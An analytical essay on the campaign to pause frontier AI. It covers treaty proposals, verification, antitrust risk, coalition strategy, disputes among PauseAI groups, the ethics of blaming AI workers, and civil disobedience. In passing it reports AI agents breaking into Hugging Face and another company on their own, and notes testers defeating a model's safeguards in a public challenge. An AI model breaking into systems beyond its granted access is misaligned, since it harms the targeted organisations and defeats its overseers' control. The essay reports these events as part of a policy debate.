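| None | Stop AI | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

PauseAI's rule tracks the danger best, but nobody knows how to define it precisely. Finke considers both asking a council of experts and using technical tests, such as whether paid testers can make a model produce harmful output. In one public challenge of that kind, several testers beat the system on all ten test cases within five days.

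So Finke recommends postponing the decision. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct.

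This treaty is more realistic than the ones protesters demand, but it gives the advantage to whichever party most wants to resume, since that party can let the halt lapse by rejecting every proposed condition and refusing the extension. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute instead want the halt to continue until somebody shows that resuming is safe. Governments would find that harder to agree to, but it would protect people better if they signed it.

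### The 2023 debate on backfiring

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to pause AI. The researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that safety researchers learn by working with the strongest models, so a pause would leave them studying outdated ones. Work might also move to less careful countries. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended. Belrose considered such a sudden leap more dangerous than steady progress because people would have less time to notice and fix problems.

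David Manheim partly answered the objection in the same debate by favouring lasting international rules over a short stop followed by a free-for-all. Finke's plan goes further by raising the limit in small steps, which would prevent a leap if governments enforced it. But Finke concedes that companies could spend a fixed-term pause preparing to restart if they expected it to lapse. Belrose's worry therefore applies more to a six-month pause than to PauseAI's proposal.

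Since 2023, continuing AI development without a pause has also come to look less steady. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, down from seven. Coxon fears that self-improving systems could compress decades of research into months, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). If so, AI capabilities might leap even without a pause, and halting before that happened would be the cautious choice.

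The evidence on safety research is more mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic gave AI agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. Existing models can evidently do a lot of safety work, so researchers would still have work to do during a pause. But the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, which fits Belrose's point that safety research needs models like these.

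OpenAI carried out the one very small trial of a pause when it stopped its own training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September it released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) says was heralded as a "generational leap". The pause was too short to have caused the leap and evidently did OpenAI little harm, but it provides almost no evidence about the effects of a halt lasting years.

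### Checking on rivals, and on China

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* by the end of July 2026. They ask Washington to support an international framework for slowing development and say that no lab can slow down alone. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports both objections.

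In principle, a conditional pledge answers Catalini's objection, because American labs would not have to stop unless Chinese ones did. But it gives every Chinese lab a veto. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. With that lead, American companies could pause briefly without being overtaken, but not for the years PauseAI has in mind.

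Any joint pause also needs a way to detect cheating. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that it uses general-purpose equipment, and that the reward for continuing in secret is huge. Countries verified compliance with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but building the methods and trust for such agreements took decades. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

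Some demands are easier to verify than others. A cap on computing power is the easiest, since inspectors can count chips and a new frontier data centre takes months to build. They would still have to find out what the machines were doing. Some researchers propose that the signatories jointly hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. These measures would help little with a ban on recursive self-improvement, because the same chips can be used for permitted and forbidden work. Inspectors would have to see inside a company's research and judge how much of it people had really directed.

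### When a joint pause looks like a cartel

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers allege the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounts to an unlawful agreement among competitors. Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, and Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

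Antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products, and customers would notice if companies never released their next models. Some critics of *Pacing the Frontier* already suspect large companies of using safety to shut out smaller ones. But executives who voice the same opinion in public have not necessarily agreed to anything, so the suit may well fail on that point.

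The problem is more awkward for Stop the AI Race. Trazzi wants each company to announce that it will stop if the others do. To make that promise credible, the companies would have to discuss dates, models and proof of compliance. The closer they came to a workable pause, the more their arrangement would resemble the agreement that the subscribers allege. A treaty or statute mostly avoids the problem, since companies that obey a government's limit are not conspiring, and American law generally protects firms that lobby for one.

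Congress or the regulators could also permit a voluntary pause. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share safety research or agree on how to inspect each other, but an agreement to stop training would be a much bigger legal risk without a law permitting it.

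## One issue or a broad coalition

Few people campaign against AI because they fear human extinction. Many more are angry about its effects on jobs, art, electricity bills, privacy or war. An alliance with them would bring the extinction campaigners more supporters, but also demands about other issues. Some of these potential allies also think warnings about extinction do harm.

### Present harms and the 2023 letter

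The first reference in the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 was a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The paper called large language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together from statistical patterns without understanding them. Within days, Bender, Gebru and their coauthors criticized the letter. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks on AI-generated media. But they thought its talk of powerful digital minds was hype that distracted people from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power.

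Some critics on this side also doubt that superintelligence is coming. Links' *It's time to confront big tech's AI offensive*, which draws on the parrots paper, calls generative AI a technological dead end. That claim has held up poorly, since OpenAI's agents have now broken into another company on their own. But the complaint about distraction could be right even if superintelligence is close. In an interview with Hayes (2026), *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, the sociologist Alex Hanna calls AI "a cudgel against the working class". A treaty on superintelligence would not help somebody whose employer has already replaced them.

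Warnings about extinction have not stopped groups with other concerns about AI from organising. More than 90 labour, consumer, environmental and other groups launched a "People's AI Action Plan" against the Trump administration's AI policy, according to the AI Now Institute. They might have received more attention without these warnings, but there is little evidence either way.

The philosopher Émile Torres belongs to both camps. Torres is a prominent critic of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and has argued with Gebru that utopian ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Torres also supports Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban. Someone who objects to building AGI at all can more easily support such a ban than a pause meant to let companies finish building it safely.

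### The case for breadth

Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that AI safety can't match the industry's money and influence unless it joins with constituencies that have their own power. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that one pro-AI political network claims to have raised $140 million. It also cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. The same pollster found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, but the marchers at Stop the AI Race in March 2026 were mostly male and nearly all white.

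McCoy expects the people AI is already hurting to fight hardest. Fear of extinction can be just as strong a motive. Huck reports that Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer, has put her degree on hold because she thinks AI could end humanity within two years. But few people share that forecast, and people who lose their jobs to AI don't need to believe any forecast to have a reason to fight.

Da Rui and Fournes say that movements whose members defend their own interests have generally done better than those whose members act for others, such as animals or future generations. They hope the public will come to see extinction as a personal threat. PauseAI's campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" tries to speed this up by starting with employment and moving on to catastrophe. In France, the campaign brought in six partner organisations, held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities and collected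 over seventy testimonies. Supporters also sent decision-makers an estimated 1,000 or more emails. These figures show that jobs attract people and partners, but they don't measure how many of those people went on to worry about extinction, which was the purpose of starting with jobs.

PauseAI US welcomes anyone who wants a pause, whatever their motives, including artists angry about copyright and actors worried about digital copies of themselves, because it reasons that a pause protects against most of the things people fear from AI. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* goes further by making the replacement of human beings the main grievance. It argues that nearly everyone would want to stop companies from making people obsolete, whereas a "pause button" is popular mainly because it is hard to object to.

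Campaigners against data centres have also won victories, and no campaign for a pause on AI development has won anything comparable. In June 2026 Seattle became the largest American city to halt data centre construction, according to Common Dreams' *Halt the Out-of-Control Tech Oligarchs*, and hundreds of people later attended 19 events in one day to demand a halt across Washington state.

### The case for a single issue

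Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would turn AI safety into an "omnicause" in which extinction gets lost among everybody's other complaints. He thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could waste both. McCoy answers that Congress will pass some kind of AI law anyway, and that whoever organises in large numbers will decide what it says. But if the public ranks extinction last among its concerns, a coalition that has to compromise will find it the easiest to drop.

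Fournes argues, more practically, that a movement needs "one clear, concrete, defensible demand" to hold together. PauseAI also wants support from across the political mainstream, and allies bring their positions on other issues with them. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* describes No Azure for Apartheid, which protests against Microsoft's dealings with Israel. A joint campaign with that group would make it hard for PauseAI to stay out of arguments about Israel.

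An ally might also get what it wants and leave.

| Grievance | What might satisfy the people who hold it | Would that slow frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and monitoring at work | Safety nets, limits on surveillance, a say for workers | Hardly |
| Art and copyright | Consent and payment for the use of their work | A little, by raising costs |
| Data centres | No construction nearby, or a wider halt | Somewhat, if companies could not build elsewhere |
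| Military use | Limits on AI weapons, an end to particular contracts | Hardly |
| Corporate power | Binding citizens' assemblies | Only if the assemblies chose to |

Organised labour would be a broad coalition's most valuable ally. The AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions with nearly 15 million members, wants limits on surveillance, protection from discrimination and worker involvement. Its president, Liz Shuler, calls the movement "not anti-technology" but "anti-greed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). Shuler has also appeared with Bernie Sanders, who wants a pause until displaced workers have safety nets, according to Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*. If Congress created those safety nets, workers would have less reason to want a pause, but superintelligence would be no safer. Some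 union leaders also embrace AI and face resistance from their own members, according to Arria's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (2026).

A coalition can guard against this by putting the demand about superintelligence in writing. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* appeals to work, family, faith and liberty, and its declaration calls for a ban on superintelligence in almost the same words as the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. But the short pledge beside the signature box mentions dignity, creativity and work, not superintelligence, so some people will sign without knowing they have backed a ban.

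### London, 28 February 2026

PauseAI and Pull the Plug, which wants citizens' assemblies with legal force, led the February march past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Transformer found that marchers often brought up data centres and water. Three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had made a flag calling AI "the thief of everything", had come because they thought AI was copying and replacing their work.

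The march was also part of a weekend of protests against data centres, coordinated by the charity Global Action Plan. Computer Weekly's *UK to see weekend protests against ‘dirty datacentres’* lists Pull the Plug among the groups taking part. CNA's *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres* presents the march as one of the weekend's biggest events but does not mention that some people were marching about extinction.

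Afterwards the marchers held an assembly, where they discussed their fears in small groups and the organisers encouraged respectful disagreement. The two groups describe the day differently. Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" and that campaigners could talk about both present harms and future disasters. Da Rui and Fournes instead describe the assembly as where people worried about present harms came to support a pause.

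### Did the marchers converge on a pause?

Fournes's speech supports the attendee's complaint that the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand. Before the assembly met, he told the crowd outside DeepMind's office that they had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Slowing down is a weaker demand than a pause, and a marcher who wanted only fewer data centres could agree to it.

David Gould, a founding director of PauseAI Australia, estimates that about half of its recruits care much less about extinction. This doesn't directly contradict da Rui and Fournes, because someone can want a pause to protect their job. But these recruits had chosen to join a group with "pause" in its name. If half of them care mainly about something else, the share was probably higher among Londoners who came to march about data centres or art, and those marchers had less reason to settle on a pause.

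Gould's figure is an impression from a chapter he calls "very, very small", and the claim about London comes only from the organisers. A secret ballot at the start and end of the assembly would have been far better evidence. Without one, the most useful evidence is what the groups did next. If Pull the Plug's supporters had been persuaded to support a pause, the group would probably have asked for one at its next big march, in December, and it did not. Some supporters may have joined PauseAI instead, but da Rui and Fournes give no figures for that.

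Gould's chapter can bring a meeting with a politician back to the subject of extinction, but nobody can keep a march on that subject when everyone brings their own placard.

### The October walkout

The National Walkout to Freeze AI on 20 October 2026 had a much broader coalition behind it. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions founded its organiser, Irreplaceable, and launched it in August. Irreplaceable lists 18 partners, including the climate groups Sunrise Movement and Climate Defenders, National Nurses United, Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen and several youth organisations. Evitable and Stop the AI Race also took part, but neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US is on the list.

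Irreplaceable raised the risk of extinction openly alongside more popular causes. On its page for the walkout, the group quotes Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger on the danger, then accuses the companies of stealing work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and spying on communities. It sums up its aims as "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". The slowdown means preventing AI systems that the group says "pose existential risks to humans and the planet".

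The message varied by city. In Boston, organisers called for a national freeze on AI development, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reports that the local organiser in Denver wanted a statewide moratorium and "real guardrails" on data centres, while students at a college in nearby Golden complained about classmates using AI to cheat. Outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, where an organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke, KQED saw a sign reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Colorado could meet the Denver demands without stopping OpenAI from training a model in another state. This is roughly what Leicht predicted, although the coalition's central demand still covered extinction.

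The partners also make it harder to win over Republicans. In August, students from the Sunrise Movement and two other groups occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington office, and police arrested 13 of them. Sunrise's director said that tech billionaires were "sending us careening into fascism", according to Common Dreams' *Stop Stealing Our Future* (2026). Data centres are unpopular with voters of both parties, so campaigning against them could appeal to both, even though most of the organisations doing so lean left.

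Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* accuses Irreplaceable of being less grassroots than it looks. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of extinction, and Irreplaceable names no donors on its public pages. Protos is openly hostile, and large campaigns normally pay organisers, but the secrecy about money is a real weakness. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". A nurse or a climate activist could reasonably ask whether her cause is one of the side roads, and an organiser who won't name the donors will find it hard to reassure her.

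Building a coalition this wide also takes years. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets aside 2027 for agreeing on a shared agenda, 2028 for pressing candidates and 2029 for passing a law, with binding rules in force by January 2030. Rehman thinks everyone could be dead before the candidates respond.

### London, 5 December 2026

Pull the Plug held its next march with Extinction Rebellion instead of PauseAI. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that hundreds of people walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. They mainly wanted tighter regulation and a halt to new data centres. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* let supporters choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. The group's invitation covered misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environment, but did not mention extinction or a pause.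 A bookkeeper named Jacqueline told ETV Bharat that AI was taking jobs and farmland while the people at the top got rich.

PauseAI UK had marched separately two weeks earlier and drawn a larger crowd, so it evidently no longer needed Pull the Plug to get a large turnout. But the recruits who joined after Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face break-in probably helped, so the size of the crowd is poor evidence that single-issue campaigns generally attract more people.

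The December demand overlaps with PauseAI's because companies need data centres to train frontier models. Britain's energy regulator has counted 140 proposed sites that could together need 50 gigawatts, more than the country's peak demand on one day in February. But builders can respond to a halt in one place by moving to another, and a Seattle organiser complained to Common Dreams of playing "whack-a-mole". Halts in enough countries would restrict training, as PauseAI's treaty is meant to. The banners in London, however, called for an end to "dirty data centres", and a company could meet that demand by using clean electricity while continuing to train stronger models.

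## Whether people at AI companies are allies or wrongdoers

PauseAI and PauseAI US want the same treaty. In late summer 2026, however, PauseAI told its supporters by email that it "officially disendorses" the American group's leadership, mostly because of what Holly Elmore says about people who work at AI companies. In the email, Maxime Fournes said PauseAI would go on pointing out harmful actions but would not "make humans the problem".

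Elmore had been criticising individuals by name for some time. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. In a long explanation, he admitted that companies like Anthropic might well destroy humanity's future. Elmore called him a "sellout". Her interviewer in *The moral critic of the AI industry* had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith but began to wonder whether that was too forgiving.

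Elmore went through a longer list in mid-2026 with Liron Shapira, a podcast host who volunteers for PauseAI US. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she called Amanda Askell one of the most egocentric people ever. Askell is the philosopher at Anthropic who writes the document that sets out the values of its model, Claude. Elmore argued that a private company has no right to choose the values of a machine it expects to become enormously powerful. That is a serious objection to Anthropic, but it doesn't show that Askell is egocentric. Elmore based that charge on her impression that Askell enjoys the attention. Shapira, who agrees with Elmore about most things, wasn't sure he agreed with her here.

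These quarrels are bitter partly because Elmore comes from the same circles as the people she attacks. She was an effective altruist, and she says Dario Amodei was the 63rd person to sign the movement's best-known charitable giving pledge. She also says many people in those circles used to deny having connections to Anthropic and now work there.

Elmore's posts also affected people who had nothing to do with the companies. One AI safety worker complained that she had compared him to a defender of slavery after he attended a conference that dozens of others in the field also attended. Someone in Britain hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they thought PauseAI endorsed her approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that in PauseAI's place he would be "frantic" to cut ties, though he did not endorse all of its reasons. He was not neutral, since Elmore had publicly criticised him too.

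Elmore did not back down, and she has defended such quarrels in an essay on infighting, which she named after the squabbling Judean rebels in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. One critic summed up her case for confrontation: this is an emergency, polite criticism is easy to ignore, an angry exchange may be the first step towards changing somebody's mind, and calling people out brings in donations and recruits.

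In October, in another interview with Shapira, *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Elmore gave her group's full name and asked listeners not to confuse it with the PauseAIs of other countries. That may not keep the groups' reputations separate. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's essay, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, had already argued that as long as the groups share a name, whatever one does will affect the other's reputation.

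### Is an attack on someone's character a form of violence?

Fournes wrote in an email that attacking people's character conflicts with PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence, both in principle and in its results. Several people who disliked Elmore's posts still found this argument absurd. Anyone who hopes for a conditional pause has to judge whether Sam Altman or Dario Amodei would keep a promise, which means judging their character by what they have done.

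The principle deserves more respect than these critics gave it. Martin Luther King wrote in *Stride Toward Freedom* (1958) that nonviolent resisters attack evil rather than the people doing it, and that they avoid "internal violence of spirit" as well as physical violence. But King was asking people not to hate their opponents, and campaigners can do that while still criticizing them, for example by saying calmly that an executive has broken his word.

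PauseAI also has practical reasons for restraint. It wants industry at the table along with citizens and politicians, and many of its staff and volunteers, including Fournes, left careers in the industry. Others may find it easier to do the same if nobody has called them evil. One critic asked why AI companies should be at the table, since their employees deserve only one vote each. The critic is right about who should decide on a pause, but once governments had decided, inspectors would still need the companies' engineers to explain what the machines were doing.

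Some commenters suggested a compromise, with organisations stating facts and individuals judging character. For example, PauseAI could say that OpenAI gave its board the power to fire the chief executive, and that Altman kept the job after the board tried to fire him. A member could add that she doesn't trust Altman. Supporters tend to repeat whatever their organisation says, and an organisation can check facts but can't know what anyone is thinking.

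This seems better than either group's position. PauseAI would stay welcoming without having to claim that harsh words are violence, and its members could say what they think. It would be hard to apply to Elmore, though, because according to one commenter, she believes a founder and her organisation are the same thing and so regards her attacks as representing her organisation's views.

### Did funders cause the break?

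One commenter partly blamed the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder of AI safety work. The fund had allegedly refused to support PauseAI because it had ruled out all advocacy. It had also allegedly ruled out anything resembling a call for violence, even jokes in which a fictional character advocates it. According to the commenter, PauseAI became so anxious about offending big donors and their political allies, many of whom PauseAI US had angered, that it started to treat criticism as violence.

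Elmore (2024), in *AMA*, wrote that PauseAI US had unexpectedly received nothing in the fund's main round that year, after several earlier grants. In mid-2026, PauseAI itself had only enough money to last until October. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots groups have received far too little compared with the rest of AI safety, and that scarcity can stop them from acting.

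But none of this shows that the fund's rules led to the email. PauseAI had already called personal attacks unethical after the attacks on Altman's home, and its code of conduct for protesters forbids verbal aggression. Its largest single funder, the Future of Life Institute, also funds PauseAI US, so the connection with Elmore evidently didn't put off every donor. A shortage of money may help explain why PauseAI made its disapproval public, but it is a poor explanation for the disapproval itself.

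Another commenter thought a funder could solve the problem of the shared name by offering Elmore a deal. She would give up the PauseAI name, start a more openly combative group under a different name, and be slightly more careful about whom she criticised.

### The argument for blame

Elmore has written that it is wrong to work for AI companies, wrong to defend them and wrong to have friends with a stake in "disempowering or destroying humanity". Her defenders think shame is a proper response to people who endanger everyone. One of them argued that a lasting halt would need AI research to become taboo, and another that the public now associates AI researchers with "the elite of tech and academia" when it ought to think of them as reckless. Their argument for blame has several steps:

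1. Building frontier AI exposes everyone to a grave risk that they have not agreed to.
2. People who work on it help to impose that risk.
3. They know this, or would know it if they faced the evidence honestly.
4. They have no adequate justification.
5. So they deserve blame.

Many of the accused, including Carlsmith and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, accept the first step. An engineer who thinks the risk is negligible disagrees with Elmore about AI rather than ethics, so Elmore would first have to change her mind about the risk.

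One objection to the second step is that no single engineer makes much difference to whether superintelligence arrives. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that making little difference is no excuse. Thousands of airmen took part in the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had not flown. Kutz holds each of them accountable because each intentionally took part in what they did together. AI engineers are a harder case, since they mean to build something useful and the danger is a side effect. But an engineer who believes that a training run might lead to human extinction, and works on it anyway, has knowingly helped to take that risk.

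Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin allow for degrees of blame in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Before counting anything in a contributor's favour, they estimate her blame roughly as

$$\text{blame} = (R \times B \times C) + (R \times S)$$

*B* is how bad the main wrong is, *C* is how much a person contributes to it, and *S* is how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. *R* is her responsibility for contributing, which depends on whether she acts freely and knows what she is contributing to. If the wrong is a serious risk of extinction, *B* is so large that even a small contribution matters. But *S* is higher for an engineer who looks forward to machines replacing people than for an alignment researcher who dreads it. If somebody could not have known about the danger, *R* is zero and so is the blame.

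Few people at the leading companies could claim that kind of ignorance. Altman has said that if we get AI wrong "it could be lights out for all of us", and Jacob Coxon reported that the people building it sincerely believe it could kill everyone. Those who don't believe it are more likely to be deceiving themselves than to be ignorant. An employee with a high salary and pleasant colleagues has strong motives to find reassuring arguments convincing, and avoiding the evidence is itself blameworthy.

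But an outsider can rarely tell self-deception from honest disagreement. When Elmore dismissed Carlsmith's long explanation as "grade A cope", she could have dismissed any reply he made in the same way. The third step is therefore stronger as a general charge against the industry's staff than against any particular person.

### "Someone worse would take the job"

Elmore calls the most common justification "the Anthropic defense", after the defendants at the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders who said they were only following orders. The employee or company says they have to build dangerous AI because otherwise someone worse would.

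The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, could get a job at a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and make faster progress. Williams objected to the idea that George obviously ought to accept, because it treats what George does with his own life as no more his concern than what the other chemist does. Williams did not say that George must refuse.

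Even if only results matter, the excuse has problems. Elmore complains that people who use it can invent whatever alternative suits them. It is also weakest for those who do the most to advance AI. A company pays a star researcher a fortune because it thinks the next candidate would be worse, so progress should slow a little if the star stays away. A junior engineer has a better case, since her replacement would probably do much the same work, though on Kutz's view she would still be accountable for taking part.

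### Should safety researchers stay?

Safety researchers at AI companies make the stronger claim that they reduce the danger. They can examine the most powerful models before anyone outside can. Campaigners also rely on this kind of technical work. An Australian PauseAI volunteer told a researcher that the group's meetings with politicians would not work without research to cite.

Elmore replies that this research now depends on the companies' permission, and that nobody can hold a company to account on those terms. Safety work might also make a dangerous project more likely to go ahead. Suppose a planned system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company builds it, and a safety team can cut this to 8%. If the team's work reassures managers and regulators, and the chance of the company building the system rises from 60% to 80% as a result, the total risk rises from 6% to 6.4%.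 These numbers are invented, but a safety researcher who wants to justify her job needs a view on both effects.

Yoshua Bengio sided with the critics on 8 October 2026 in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Like Elmore, he asked safety-minded staff to leave, but he addressed them in the title as people who care about safety. This suggests that campaigners can ask employees to make a large sacrifice without insulting them.

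Leaving an AI company also makes it easier to speak about the risks. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* describes interviews about the risk of extinction that Palisade Research published with current and former employees of AI companies. Most came from former employees, because the companies discourage current ones from discussing the risk, mainly through cultural pressure. Robert O'Callahan, who worked at Google on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, resigned because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. He said he had enjoyed the work and loved the people.

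Hubinger is an exception, since he publicly backed Coxon's warning and kept his job at Anthropic. Coxon's account would have been easier to dismiss if nobody still at the company had confirmed it, which is a reason for some people to stay, as long as they speak up.

Choosing Anthropic as the careful company became harder to defend on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers, who include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, but some signers want AI to develop faster, so the total does not measure support for a pause.

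If the statement is right, a researcher can't justify joining Anthropic by saying that it is safe. She could still say that she makes an unsafe company less dangerous. Lepora and Goodin think that a person can be complicit in a wrong and still be right to contribute to it. They discuss the aid workers who fed Rwandan refugees in camps that the organisers of the 1994 genocide controlled. The aid sustained the killers as well as everybody else, but withdrawing it meant abandoning people who needed food and medicine. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières pulled out that year, while other sections stayed longer.

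Elmore mostly skips this possibility. A commenter who admires some of her posts proposed a more useful standard, under which working for an AI company can be reasonable for someone who works almost exclusively on safety or has made a detailed public commitment about how to use their influence there. Outsiders could check whether an employee had met either condition, but not whether the employee privately believes they are helping.

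### "Nuremberg trials" for AI developers

In *Holly's basilisk*, Elmore imagines that a disaster frightens the world into a pause, and asks what would then happen to the people responsible. She suggests "the Berkeley trials, perhaps", modeled on those at Nuremberg. The title refers to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence tortures people who did not help build it, though Elmore's version threatens those who did.

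She told Shapira that she did not want vigilante justice and was not advocating executions. She wanted the trials to be international, and said defendants who helped to fix the problem might be spared prison. She had written the essay mainly for potential defendants, so that they would consider how the world might see them later and leave while they could.

Critics took the comparison as a threat of state violence. They understood "Nuremberg trials" to mean that the winners set up a special court and execute their enemies for newly invented crimes. One critic cited Julius Streicher, a Nazi publisher whose propaganda had been legal in Germany. The tribunal convicted him only of crimes against humanity and sentenced him to death. By the same logic, someone who merely argued for building AGI could end up on trial.

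One defender of the idea replied that civilised societies hold trials instead of resorting to violence. He argued that the ordinary view would be that the state should prosecute people who are building a machine that might kill everyone. He wanted existing courts to apply existing law, such as the offence of reckless endangerment, and said everyone should respect the verdict even if the courts acquitted the companies.

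That is a reasonable proposal, but it differs from Elmore's. In her essay, she anticipates the defence that no law forbade building superintelligence, and replies that the defendants at Nuremberg said the same. She also told Shapira that the trials would require a new kind of crime against humanity. The critics are therefore right that she has retroactive punishment in mind, which the US Constitution bars Congress and the states from imposing.

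Nuremberg is also a weaker precedent than she suggests. The tribunal also tried many of the defendants for war crimes, which treaties had banned decades earlier. The strongest justification for applying new law to the Nazi leaders was that they had controlled the law in force at the time. AI developers work under elected governments that could ban superintelligence but have so far chosen not to, so those governments share the responsibility.

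Shapira objected more simply that campaigners should first get a law passed and then punish people who break it. By October, Shapira was reporting "increasing agreement" with Elmore's case for jailing AI developers.

Other critics objected on strategic grounds, citing Sun Tzu's advice to leave an enemy a way out. They argued that people who expect to go to prison after a pause have a strong reason to prevent one. Elmore's offer of leniency in return for cooperation partly addresses this objection. But Coxon helped to train frontier models and would be an obvious defendant. Anyone with a similar record who was considering speaking out would be safer keeping quiet, unless the people calling for trials also promised immunity to those who leave.

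## When breaking the law is morally justified

In June 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Stop AI activist Wynd Kaufmyn for helping to blockade OpenAI's headquarters. Kaufmyn admitted sitting in front of the chained door but said she had to because OpenAI was putting everyone's life at risk. California law has a narrow test for that defense, and moral philosophers have proposed several broader ones.

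### King, Rawls, Brownlee and Delmas

Martin Luther King wrote his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* in April 1963, after police arrested him for marching in defiance of a court order. He was replying to eight white clergymen who had called the protests untimely. King listed four steps for a nonviolent campaign: confirming that an injustice exists, negotiating, preparing to take blows without returning them, and only then taking direct action. Birmingham's shopkeepers had promised to remove their segregation signs and had mostly broken the promise, so King wanted to create enough tension that the city would have to negotiate. He considered a law unjust if, among other things, it bound people who had been kept from voting on it. He wrote that anyone who broke such a law had to do so openly, lovingly and "with a willingness to accept the penalty".

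John Rawls turned similar ideas into conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He had in mind a nearly just society, whose citizens normally ought to obey even laws they dislike. In such a society, civil disobedience is a public, nonviolent appeal to the majority's own sense of justice, and protesters accept punishment to show that they still respect the law. Rawls thought it justified when:

1. the injustice is substantial and clear;
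2. protesters have made lawful appeals in good faith, and more of them would probably be fruitless;
3. the groups with an equally good case for breaking the law are few enough that there would be no serious disorder if they all did it.

He added that protesters should also ask whether the protest is wise, since a justified protest can still backfire.

Kimberley Brownlee sets less demanding conditions in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012). People who break the law must hold a sincere conviction, judge others by the same standard, accept the risks of acting on it and try to communicate with the people they want to persuade. She argues that people who meet these conditions have a limited moral right to disobey, even when they are wrong about the cause. Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that disobedience can even be a duty. One of her grounds is the Samaritan duty to rescue people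 from serious danger when this doesn't require unreasonable risk or sacrifice. She also defends some covert and offensive law-breaking that neither King nor Rawls would have called civil.

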